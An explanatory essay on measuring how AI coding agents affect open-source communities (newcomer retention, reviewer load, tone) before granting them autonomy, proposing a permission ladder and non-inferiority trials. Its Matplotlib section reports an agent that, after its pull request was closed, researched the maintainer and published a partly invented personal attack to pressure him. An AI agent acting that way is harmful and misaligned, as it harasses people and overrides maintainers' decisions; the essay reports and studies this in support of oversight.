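# Measuring an AI agent's effect on human communities before granting it autonomy

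## Why good work by an agent does not settle whether it should act alone

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering its user. In a community of volunteers, it might propose a change to a shared program, report a fault or reply to people in a discussion. Its autonomy level is the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one. Communities considering raising that level usually ask first whether the agent does good work. They also need to know whether beginners still join and stay, whether reviewers can keep up with incoming work, and how everyone treats one another. Open-source software is the main setting for studying an agent's effects on people, because its work happens in public and researchers have followed its newcomers for two decades. The other setting is Wikipedia, whose volunteers have the longest record of working alongside automated tools.

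### How an open-source project takes in work

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site where strangers can offer help. They can report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue, which is a public note, or propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. A maintainer must review each pull request and then either accept ("merge") or close it. Maintainers run the project, often as volunteers, and much of their work is review, in which they read the code, ask for changes, wait for a new version and read again.

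Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, shows how much of this machinery exists for beginners. According to its *Contributing guide*, the maintainers mark some issues "good first issue". These are well documented, are not urgent and need no deep knowledge of the library's internals. First-time contributors can claim one only by opening a pull request for it, and the maintainers may close duplicates. The maintainers ask them to see one pull request through review before opening a second, partly because people learn from the process. New contributors can also join a monthly meeting and use a chat room where core developers help with their first few attempts.

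That is a lot of help for changes that are often tiny. The maintainers offer it because, as they write in the guide, they hope newcomers "will continue to participate in our development community". Volunteers leave for many reasons, and a project can replace them only with newcomers who learned and stayed. So a maintainer may leave an easy bug unfixed so that a beginner can learn on it.

### What agents now do in these projects

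*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model running in a loop with access to tools. The model receives a task and proposes a step, such as editing a file or running the tests. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. Some developers approve every step, while others give the agent a bug report and get back a finished pull request.

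GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, about six times the March number (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, citing the company's annual *Octoverse*, 2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period. GitHub treats these figures as minimums because it counts only the agents it can detect. The figures also imply that pull requests with no detected agent grew from roughly 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Either people also opened many more pull requests, or a good part of that growth came from agents GitHub did not detect.

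Other counts are lower or higher depending on which signs of agent use the researchers can see. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests around the start of December and found a visible agent mark on 17.8%. In their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes and colleagues count projects instead. They estimate that by early April agents had left traces in 26% to 33% of about 128,000 older projects, and in 72% to 76% of nearly 13,000 projects created after August 2025. A single configuration file is enough to include a project in that count, and many of the newer projects are tools for AI agents, so the figures are weak evidence of who does most of the work in an established volunteer project.

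Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes, but their competence on a single task is no longer the main unknown for a maintainer deciding what to let them do alone.

### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026 an agent opened a pull request to Matplotlib, and the trouble that followed had almost nothing to do with the code. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer who dealt with it, described what happened in four blog posts. In the first, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database holds in full, he writes that Matplotlib has around 130 million downloads a month and that coding agents had brought it a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers had responded by requiring that any new code have a human behind it who can show that they understand it.

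The pull request, number 31132, came from an account called crabby-rathbun. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it answered an issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a minor possible speed improvement. The account's website presented its owner as "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw, a program people use to run agents on their own computers, often with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request. He explained, as quoted in Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German news site heise, that the author described itself as an AI agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

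Soon afterwards the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the pull request. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and the wider internet for material. In the post, the agent attributed the closure to insecurity and prejudice, and compared its own claimed 36% speed-up with a 25% speed-up of Shambaugh's. Shambaugh says some of the post's details were invented. He replied in the thread that personal attacks like this would normally lead to an immediate ban, that he would hold off because the situation was new, and that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible. A day later a second post appeared on the agent's blog with an apology and a promise to read project guidelines more carefully. The agent kept opening pull requests elsewhere.

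Shambaugh writes in his second post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, that he found the speed improvement himself and spent longer writing up the issue, describing the solution and measuring the gain than he would have spent making the change. He did this to give a beginner a manageable first task, and he considers the effort wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would not have merged the agent's code anyway. One reader objected in the comments that a human beginner would then have wasted their time too. Another replied that a person would at least have learned something from the review, which is the better argument if the issue was meant to teach.

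The attack had some effect. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. He also spent hours that same day drafting a reply. The news site Ars Technica then had to admit that its coverage of the affair included quotations an AI tool had made up and attributed to him.

It took longer to learn who was behind the agent, and part of the answer is still in dispute. For his third post, also in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh plotted the account's activity and found a continuous stretch of 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. The operator then came forward anonymously with a statement, which Shambaugh reproduced in his fourth post, in the same database. The statement describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator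 had told the agent to find bugs, open pull requests, answer comments and blog about its work, and had then left it mostly alone, sending replies of five to ten words such as "you respond, dont ask me". After hearing of the bad reaction, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The agent ran for another six days after the attack. The operator also released its personality file, which contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!" but no instruction to harm anyone.

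The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, but nobody can check this. The statement is also garbled on this very point. In one line, read literally, the operator admits to telling the agent what to say, though a missing "not" seems likelier. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the piece without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person posing as one. The round-the-clock activity and the speed of the research favour the first explanation, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because an operator could have sent one instruction at any point during those 59 hours.

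Whether the agent acted alone or its operator approved the attack matters a good deal for a decision about autonomy. If the agent acted alone, a rule that a person must approve every public post might have stopped the attack. If the operator approved it, that safeguard was already in place and failed, and Matplotlib lacked a way to hold the operator to account. Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters little, because personal attacks that are easy to produce are a threat either way.

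### Testing the output and testing the social effect

A pull request to Matplotlib does more than add code. It also claims an issue, takes up a reviewer's time and starts a conversation, and a beginner can learn from making one. In its post, the agent demanded, in Mossdorf's rendering, "Judge the code, not the programmer". This principle is appealing for code review, and many human contributors would agree with it, but it leaves out the other effects of a pull request.

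A test of an agent's output evaluates the contribution. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, describes a typical design. The researchers chose 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the person who wrote the original fix had also written automatic tests for it. The researchers built a working environment for each issue so that an agent had a fair chance of finishing alone, and nobody else in either project had to be involved.

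Output tests can also follow the code over time. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, traced 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 from humans in the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. (If 10% of human changes needed fixing, about 15% of the agents' would.) The same agent supplied 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work. This test is more demanding than checking whether code passes on the first day, and its results suggest that the quality of merged agent code still lags somewhat. But it measures only the code, not whether the fixes wore out their reviewers or whether a beginner had wanted to work on the original issue.

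A test of social effect measures what people do after the agent has acted, such as whether first-time contributors come back, how long maintainers spend on review, and whether they keep reviewing. It requires a live community, weeks or months of waiting, and an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. The result is also specific to the community and to how much the agent contributes. An agent that opens two pull requests a month may do a project no harm, while the same agent opening two hundred could overwhelm it, and its score on METR's kind of test would be the same in both cases.

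### Three outcomes that can worsen while the code stays good

Newcomer retention is the share of newcomers who contribute again within a stated period. An agent can damage it by doing easy work well. Under Matplotlib's rules, the first pull request claims the issue, so an agent that answers every "good first issue" within minutes leaves beginners nothing to start on, especially if its fixes are reliable. Retention alone can miss this, because if fewer beginners get in and those who do are the most determined, the share who return may even rise. Evaluators therefore also need to track how many newcomers arrive.

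Reviewer load, the human time and attention that contributions require, grows with their number even when all of them are sound. Suppose a project receives 30 pull requests a month and each takes 40 minutes to review, for a total of 20 hours. If 60 more of the same quality arrive, the same volunteers need 60 hours. Agents' pull requests may also take longer to check, because 87% of them change several files, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent, according to GitHub figures reported by Rojas. The effort of writing a change used to keep the queue short. *agentic smack down*, by Fuqua, quotes a comment in the thread from Tim Hoffmann, another Matplotlib maintainer, that "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code."

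Tone is how people are treated in discussion, from courtesy through dismissiveness to open hostility. The Matplotlib attack is an extreme example, and it would have been no better if the 36% speed-up had been real and robust. People could also damage tone in response to agents. Matplotlib's maintainers now bar outside agents from opening issues, pull requests or comments, ask contributors to disclose any use of AI, and reject low-value contributions that they believe an AI wrote. These rules are understandable for people with little time, but sooner or later someone will wrongly suspect a nervous beginner with stiff English of using AI and reply curtly.

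None of the three has to get worse. Shambaugh himself sees a lot of potential for agents to improve software, and an agent that cleared a backlog of dull repairs could save maintainers hours. A beginner who gets a prompt, patient answer from an agent may be more likely to return than one who waits a week for a volunteer to reply.

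## Stating the decision so that data can refute it

No result would settle the question "Should this agent have more autonomy?" One maintainer can point to the repairs the agent finished, another to a beginner who left, and both may be right. A claim that data can refute has to name the new permission, the people it might affect, the outcome, the period and the amount of harm that would count as failure. For example, a project could test the claim that if the agent is allowed to open pull requests without approval, the share of newcomers who contribute again within six months will fall by less than 5 percentage points.

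### A ladder of permissions

For an agent in an open-source project, the possible permissions form a rough ladder:

1. **Drafts only.** The agent writes code or text for one person, who edits it and posts it as their own.
2. **Posts after approval.** The agent prepares a pull request or comment, and a person approves each one before it appears.
3. **Opens pull requests alone.** Maintainers first see the change when it reaches their queue.
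4. **Replies to newcomers alone.** The agent answers beginners' questions without anyone reading the answer first.
5. **Reviews.** The agent asks for changes or recommends acceptance, and a maintainer makes the final decision.
6. **Merges.** The agent accepts changes into the project, and people can only undo them afterwards.

Projects' own rules support part of this order. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from very popular projects. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI for code, though 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change. For communication, more policies forbid AI (27.8%) than permit it (13.9%), which is why replies are placed above pull requests. However, more than half of the policies have no rule on communication, and a project with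 plenty of reviewers but nobody to answer questions might sensibly allow replies first.

LLVM, a large project that makes tools for building compilers, allows agents to go no further than posting after approval. Its policy bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval and review tools that publish unchecked comments. It also bars AI from fixing any "good first issue", so a permission can depend on the task as well as the kind of action.

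### What published autonomy scales leave out

Scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea machines remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which defines each level by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. Over the next three levels, the user becomes a collaborator who shares the work, then a consultant who gives feedback while the agent leads, then an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off. At the highest level, the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

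Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each step. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, after seeing evidence that it stays within that level. This is useful for a community because a high test score does not entitle an agent to more autonomy.

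But the "user" in this scheme is whoever asks the agent to do something. In the Matplotlib case that was the anonymous operator, and the scale leaves out Shambaugh, the maintainer. A contributor could approve every step an agent takes and still flood a project with pull requests, and the agent would still be rated as having low autonomy.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has the same limitation, although it draws on real use. Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each action themselves in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues against rules that require people to approve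 every action. The company also sampled nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, though this is probably an overestimate, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

The argument against mandatory approval is reasonable for someone watching an agent work on their own computer. It is weaker for a maintainer, who cannot interrupt a stranger's agent and sees only what it posts. "Reversible" also has a narrower meaning in software than in a community. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a scheme based on how much accountability an organisation will accept, gives a coding agent's changes to a repository as an example of a reversible action. Restoring the old code takes seconds but does not give maintainers back the time they spent reviewing the changes.

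*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, yet those people rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent did. A community should therefore base its ladder on what reaches other people without a check, and should grant each permission itself. The ladder should also specify who approves, since an operator's approval saves maintainers time but protects them less than their own approval would.

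### From an agent's action to a community outcome

For each permission, evaluators should write down how it could cause harm, step by step, and the early signs they would expect. The table gives one plausible path for each permission.

| New permission | How it could harm the community | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Beginners submit work they do not understand and learn little from it | Newcomers cannot explain their own changes |
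| Posts after approval | People approve out of habit, and reviewers receive careless work | Approvals take seconds while review hours rise |
| Opens pull requests alone | The agent fixes easy issues fast, fewer beginners find a first task, and fewer make a second contribution | Open beginner tasks and first contributions fall |
| Replies to newcomers alone | Newcomers get answers but meet nobody, so they have less reason to stay | Newcomers and maintainers talk less |
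| Reviews | The agent asks for endless small changes and newcomers give up | More newcomers abandon pull requests midway |
| Merges | Maintainers stop reading changes, and fewer people learn to review | The number of active human reviewers falls |

There is some evidence that fast fixes lead to fewer second contributions, though the best evidence points to a slightly different mechanism. Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, followed 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025. After January 2024, the average share of issues with a beginner label dropped from 0.91% to 0.63%. Maintainers also merged a smaller share of newcomers' pull requests for those issues, 61.9% in the second year and 42.2% in the fourth. Newcomers stayed interested, taking up about 27% of the labelled issues throughout.

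The beginner tasks became scarcer because maintainers labelled fewer of them. In two projects, yt-dlp and Godot, this happened around the time the maintainers were acting against spam, and Hoshikawa and colleagues describe the connection with AI as anecdotal. If the connection is real, agents can reduce the supply of beginner tasks without solving any, because maintainers tire of the poor contributions the label attracts and use it less. An evaluator who counted only the easy issues an agent had fixed would miss this effect.

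The 27% figure also gives a rough estimate of the direct effect. If an agent fixed 40 random beginner issues, about 11 of them would be issues that newcomers would otherwise have taken up. The loss would be smaller if some of those newcomers found another task, and larger if the agent chose the issues that newcomers like best.

Even drafts carry some risk. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) warns that newcomers who rely on agents to write their pull requests may learn less and have only an illusion of progress. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a randomised study in which developers who used AI help to learn an unfamiliar Python library scored lower on comprehension and debugging. Whether lower scores lead people to leave a project still needs data. But a trial that compares unapproved posts with approved ones will measure only the extra harm from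 dropping approval, not the harm the agent was already doing.

### Why "no significant change" is not enough

Suppose a project lets an agent reply to newcomers on its own and then reports "no significant change" in how many of them return. The data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a serious loss of newcomers, especially if the project had few to count. Under a rule of "more autonomy unless we see significant harm", a project that collects less data is therefore more likely to give a harmful agent more autonomy.

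Some communities already put the burden of proof on the contributor. LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* requires a human author to attest to the value of every contribution, which must be worth the time it takes to review. Non-inferiority testing similarly puts the burden of proof on whoever seeks a permission. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers safety, where the aim is to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount, which is very close to what a community needs to know about an agent.

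Let δ be the retention rate with the new permission minus the rate without it, and let Δ be the margin. Evaluators assume that the harm is unacceptable (δ ≤ −Δ) unless the data refute this. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for δ, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The permission passes if the whole interval lies above −Δ. An agent whose true harm is as large as the margin would pass at most 2.5% of the time.

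Here are two imaginary trials with a margin of 5 percentage points:

| | Observed change in retention | 95% confidence interval | Includes zero? | Rules out a 5-point fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | −1 point | −8 to +6 | Yes | No |
| Trial B | −1 point | −4 to +2 | Yes | Yes |

Both teams could truthfully report "no significant change", but only trial B justifies going ahead. In trial A, the project might still be losing 8 of every 100 newcomers because of the permission. Trial A has not shown that the agent is harmful either, so the sensible response is to keep the current permission and collect more data.

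An interval from −4 to −1 would also pass. It shows that the agent does some harm, but less than the limit the community set. People who would object to that result should ask for a smaller margin before the trial begins.

Careless work is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority trial because it can hide harm and produce a pass. In an ordinary trial it tends to hide a benefit, which gives researchers a reason to avoid it. The European Medicines Agency therefore expects researchers running a non-inferiority trial to show that it could have detected a difference. If half the projects with a new permission never switched the agent on, a true fall of 8 points in the others would look like an average fall of 4, which might pass a test with a 5-point margin.

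A community usually cares about several outcomes. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the written decision rule that the streaming company Spotify uses in this situation. "Success" metrics have to improve, while "guardrail" metrics must pass a non-inferiority test. For an agent, faster bug fixes might be the success metric, with newcomer retention, reviewer load and tone as guardrails. Schultzberg and colleagues show that because every guardrail must pass, there is no need to make each test stricter to avoid approving a harmful change. However, requiring every guardrail to pass makes it more likely that a harmless change will be rejected. If a harmless agent has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent guardrails, it has only a 51% chance of passing them all.

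### Who should set the margin

Statistics cannot determine how many lost newcomers an agent's help is worth. The developer knows the agent best but benefits from a generous margin. Maintainers have to live with the result, but they might accept losing newcomers in exchange for a shorter queue. Newcomers bear most of the loss, and many have not yet arrived when the community decides.

Medicine has the same problem and has not handled it especially well. *How do we know a treatment is good enough?* (Attard, Totton and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had worked on 41 non-inferiority trials. Researchers sought opinions on the margin in 24 of the trials but consulted patients in only four, and 22% of respondents had no confidence that the margin reflected patients' views. In 44% of the trials, the feasible sample size influenced the choice of margin. *Through the looking glass* describes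 investigators who work out the largest trial they can afford and justify the margin afterwards. The European Medicines Agency rejects this practice. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a meaningful loss, the researchers should say so.

Guidance differs on whether expected benefits should widen the margin. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* favors considering a treatment's other benefits and, ideally, having patients, clinicians and researchers set the margin together. The European Medicines Agency does not allow assumed advantages to justify a wider margin at the planning stage. The stricter rule is better for agents because it is easy to promise that an agent will save maintainers time. Time savings that a project has already measured at a lower rung are fairer to weigh.

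The best arrangement is probably a small panel of maintainers and recent newcomers, including a few who left. The developer can supply information but should not vote. The panel should publish its margin before anyone sees results and let the wider community object, much as Wikipedia's volunteers discuss bots before approving them. LLVM set a precedent for this kind of community review when its Project Council accepted the AI policy after public discussion, having found "broad community support".

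### An example with 60 projects

A hypothetical foundation supports 60 open-source projects that all use the same agent, and a person approves each of the agent's posts. The foundation picks 30 projects at random and lets the agent open pull requests and reply to people there without approval. The other 30 keep the approval step. Each project gets about 20 newcomers during the trial, so each group has about 600. Normally, 20% of newcomers contribute again within six months.

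The panel sets a margin of 5 percentage points, so the foundation must be able to rule out a fall from 20% to 15%. In a typical project, that means three newcomers return instead of four. Before agreeing to this margin, the panel should consider the loss both as one person per project, which may sound tolerable, and as a quarter of everyone who would have stayed.

Medical researchers spell out such a claim in parts, and the foundation can do the same:

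- **Population:** everyone who makes a first contribution to one of the 60 projects during the trial.
- **Comparison:** permission to post without approval, against approval of every post.
- **Outcome:** whether the person contributes to the same project again within six months.
- **Summary:** the difference between the two groups' return rates, in percentage points.
- **Disruptions:** a project that switches its agent off early stays in the group it was drawn for.

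The rule on disruptions matters because the projects that switch the agent off may be the ones where it caused trouble, and dropping them would make the agent look safer. Keeping them also weakens the trial, since their newcomers will have had little contact with the agent. The foundation should therefore record how much the agent posts in each project and decide in advance the level of activity below which the trial cannot show that the agent is safe.

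If the lower end of the 95% interval is −5 points or below, the foundation keeps the approval step. Before the trial starts, the foundation should calculate whether 1,200 newcomers are enough to give a harmless agent a fair chance of passing. Because the trial tests two permissions together, the foundation could not tell from a bad result whether the pull requests or the replies had driven people away.

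## What makes newcomers stay or leave

In the foundation's trial, 80% of newcomers would not contribute again within six months even if nothing changed. Some only wanted to fix one bug. Others changed jobs, or gave up after waiting three weeks for an answer. An agent can influence only some of these departures, so evaluators need to know why people leave before deciding what to record.

### Life events and the project's own part

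The clearest evidence on life events comes from established contributors. In *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?*, Miller, Widder and colleagues (2019) identified people who had made at least 100 commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub in each of three consecutive half-years, then five or fewer in the next. They asked 702 of these people why their activity had dropped, and 151 answered. The most common reason, with 37 mentions, was a new job that did not support open-source work. A change of role or project had 25 mentions, loss of interest 24, and lack of support from peers 16. People who worked mostly on nights and weekends, who are more likely to be volunteers, gave social reasons most often.

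These answers probably understate how much the projects contributed to people leaving. The sample consists of people who stopped contributing almost everywhere on GitHub, so it leaves out anyone who left one unpleasant project and joined another. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may also have given a polite reason instead of the real one. Lack of time also depends partly on the project, because a maintainer with three free hours a week has enough time until reviews start taking six.

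Some newcomers leave for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a graduation or a new baby. In a randomised trial, such events should be about equally common in both groups, so they add noise without favouring either group. They are a bigger problem in a simple before-and-after comparison. For example, a project that relies on students may lose many of them when term starts, regardless of what its agent did over the summer.

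### People who try and never get in

Counting newcomers from their first accepted change leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Almost There*, call these people quasi-contributors. They found 10,099 of them in 21 popular projects, about 70% as many as the people who got a change accepted, so roughly four in ten of those who tried never succeeded. In five of the projects, quasi-contributors outnumbered successful contributors.

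Steinmacher and colleagues also surveyed the quasi-contributors and received 335 replies. About a third disagreed with the decision to reject their pull request, and around 30% said it had discouraged or stopped them from sending another. Only 6.5% of those invited replied, so the true shares could be quite different. Respondents mainly said their pull request was rejected because another had duplicated or replaced it, or because the team had a different vision for the project. A manual check of 263 pull requests found similar reasons.

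Where agents are involved, duplicated work is the main reason for newcomers leaving that evaluators should watch for. An agent that fixes issues within minutes can make a beginner's half-finished work redundant, and the beginner may give up even if everyone is polite. The foundation's trial should therefore define a "first contribution" as the first pull request a person opens, whether or not it is accepted, and evaluators should record whether an agent's change replaced it.

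Other newcomers abandon a pull request while it is still open. *On Wasted Contributions* (2021) found that this is more likely when the change is complex, the contributor is a novice or the review is long. It also examined 354 abandoned pull requests and found that the most frequent reason was obstacles on the contributor's side, followed by hurdles that maintainers set during review. An agent that fills the review queue can make reviews longer, and so drive newcomers away even if it never interacts with them.

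### Fifteen barriers, then 58

*A systematic literature review on the barriers faced by newcomers* (Steinmacher, Silva and colleagues, 2014) identifies 15 barriers to a newcomer's first code contribution and sorts them into five groups. The review draws on the 20 papers, out of 333, that had evidence about such barriers, and it links each barrier to the passages that support it.

| Group | Examples of barriers |
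|---|---|
| Social interaction | No reply or a late one; a rude or unhelpful reply; little contact with project members |
| Previous knowledge | Little experience of the subject, the technology or the project's practices |
| Finding a way to start | No suitable first task; no mentor |
| Documentation | Outdated pages; too many pages; unclear comments in the code |
| Technical hurdles | Trouble setting up the software; complex code; complex architecture |

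Social barriers are the most studied, appearing in at least 12 of the 20 studies, but they aren't necessarily the most common reason newcomers leave. Twelve of the studies used mailing-list archives, where unanswered questions are easy to find. Someone who gives up after failing to compile the program leaves no public trace, and only one study provided evidence on setup trouble.

*Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution* (Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller list of 58 barriers, 45 technical and 13 social. The list draws on the literature, feedback from nine students, 24 answers to an open question about newcomers' difficulties, and interviews with 36 developers from 14 projects. Neither list shows how many people each barrier stops, and only six of the interviewees had dropped out.

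The interviews show that newcomers and experienced members see different problems. Six of the 13 social barriers concern how newcomers communicate, such as unclear messages, weak English or shyness, and only experienced members mentioned these. Both groups mentioned difficulty finding a mentor, which came up in seven projects. An evaluator who asks only maintainers why beginners leave will therefore hear a lot about newcomers' poor communication.

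Removing a barrier does not necessarily keep newcomers. *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor* (Turzo, Sultana and Bosu, 2024) checked 15 published recommendations for newcomers, many of them based on interviews and surveys, against the records of 1,160 projects. Following four of the recommendations was associated with a better chance of getting a first change accepted in most settings, and following four others with a worse chance in most projects. These are correlations, but they are a good reason to treat the barrier lists as suggestions for what to measure, and to be wary of an agent that gives every beginner the standard advice.

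### What early replies and early help predict

A newcomer's first exchanges with a project partly predict whether they stay. *A Large Scale Study of Long-Time Contributor Prediction for GitHub Projects* describes a model that uses 63 features of a developer's profile, project, contacts and activity in the first month. Given one person who became a long-term contributor and one who did not, the model would rank the long-term contributor higher more than three times out of four. Early signs could therefore give a trial some warning before the six months are up, though they may stop predicting who stays once an agent changes the project's usual conditions.

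Researchers have studied replies more than any other sign of whether newcomers will stay, and the findings conflict. According to the review by Steinmacher and colleagues, Jensen and colleagues found that newcomers who got a reply within 48 hours were more likely to keep participating. In Freenet, a project for anonymous communication, 29 people received no reply to their first post and never appeared on the developers' list again. But in Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, newcomers who got no reply were no more likely to drop out than those who got one.

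Zhou and Mockus studied long-term contributors to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and GNOME, a desktop for Linux. Newcomers whose peers were productive and closely connected were more likely to become long-term contributors. Surprisingly, newcomers who received very fast replies had lower odds of doing so, by 28% in Mozilla and 39% in GNOME. Zhou and Mockus treated a very fast reply as a sign of low attention, presumably because someone who answers at once has not thought much about the question.

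An agent always replies fast, so the speed of its replies isn't a measure of attention. Newcomers might experience these replies as prompt help or as a brush-off, and we can't tell which from the older studies. Evaluators should record the time to the first human reply separately from the time to the first reply of any kind. Otherwise the project will look very responsive as soon as the agent is switched on, even if maintainers stop writing to newcomers entirely.

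Expert help also has a mixed record. In *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 48,402 closed "good first issues" and found that expert involvement was associated with more successful first contributions but lower retention afterwards. Experts, defined as the top 20% of a project's contributors by commits over the previous year, took part in about 70% of the issues. When an expert replied after a newcomer, half of the replies came within 8.5 hours.

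It is unlikely that the experts scared people off. They may have stepped in where a newcomer was struggling, or helped people finish who were never going to return. Tan and colleagues think that newcomers' own ability and willingness matter most for retention. Whatever the reason, helpful agents could produce the same pattern, and it can mislead anyone who looks only at the percentage who return. Here is an invented example:

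| | Opened a first pull request | Had it accepted | Contributed again | Return rate among those accepted | Return rate among all who tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 100 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 10% |
| With the agent | 100 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 12% |

The agent helps 20 more people get a change accepted, and two more people stay. But the retention rate among people who had a change accepted would fall by 5 points, enough to fail the foundation's test.

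### Wikipedia's decline

When volunteers automate the way they reject poor work, well-meaning newcomers may leave, as seems to have happened on Wikipedia. The number of active editors on the English edition grew quickly until 2007 and then declined for years. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger, Morgan and Riedl (2013) classified a sample of newcomers by hand, according to their first edits, to test whether worse newcomers could explain the decline. The share acting in good faith had stayed fairly steady, but established editors were rejecting more of the good-faith newcomers' work, and fewer of those newcomers were staying.

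Automated tools were part of the explanation. As Wikipedia became popular, it attracted a lot of vandalism, and volunteers wrote software to deal with it. Some bots undid suspicious edits without human involvement. Other programs, such as Huggle, showed volunteers a queue of suspicious edits and let them undo one and send a standard warning in moments. These tools were a sensible response to vandalism, but they also made it very easy to reject a newcomer's honest, clumsy first edit without explanation. Halfaker and colleagues concluded that stricter quality control and the tools behind it were key causes of the fall in retention. In a passage quoted by Steinmacher and colleagues, Halfaker's group writes that a newcomer now has to get past an "impersonal wall of semi-automated rejection". The group also found that Wikipedia's rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

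Wikipedia is a single, unusual encyclopedia, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated the parts of the Wikipedia analysis they could on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia and found much the same pattern. Newcomers whose work other editors rejected were less likely to stay, and rules became entrenched as communities aged.

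The replication suggests that rejection deters newcomers well beyond Wikipedia, but it does not isolate the effect of Wikipedia's tools. Automation may have worsened the decline by making rejection faster and colder, even if the decline would have happened without it. Both studies are also observational, and people whose edits get rejected may differ from others in ways that no classification captures.

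Smaller studies suggest that how newcomers are rejected matters. Steinmacher and colleagues cite work by Faulkner and colleagues, who reworded the first warning that Wikipedia's newcomers receive, which led them to contribute more. Choi and colleagues found that welcome messages, technical help and constructive criticism slowed the usual drop in newcomers' editing. The Teahouse, a help forum for new editors, was later tested in a randomised trial.

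In open-source projects, an agent that reviews pull requests is the obvious parallel to Huggle. A project's defences against other people's agents are a less obvious one, because stock rejections meant for agents will also reach some honest beginners. Evaluators should therefore track how often maintainers reject newcomers' work and whether they explain why, even in projects whose own agent doesn't review anything.

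### How an agent could change each barrier

Software for helping newcomers existed long before today's agents. Santos, Felizardo and colleagues (2024), in *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects*, reviewed 32 studies of such tools and found that they addressed only 18 of the 58 barriers. Most of the evaluations were laboratory experiments, many with no human participants, so they provide little evidence of whether newcomers stayed. Agents can try to address far more of the barriers than these tools did, but they can also do more damage.

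Agents can help most with **technical hurdles**. One student in the studies behind the 2014 review called compiling a program "a nightmare" because of everything else it needed. An agent can read the error message, identify the missing piece and suggest a fix at any hour. But an agent that adds code faster than anyone tidies it up could gradually make the program harder for later newcomers to learn, and a six-month trial would probably miss this. The review by Steinmacher and colleagues cites an analysis of 450 projects in which more complex code was associated with fewer contributions from new developers.

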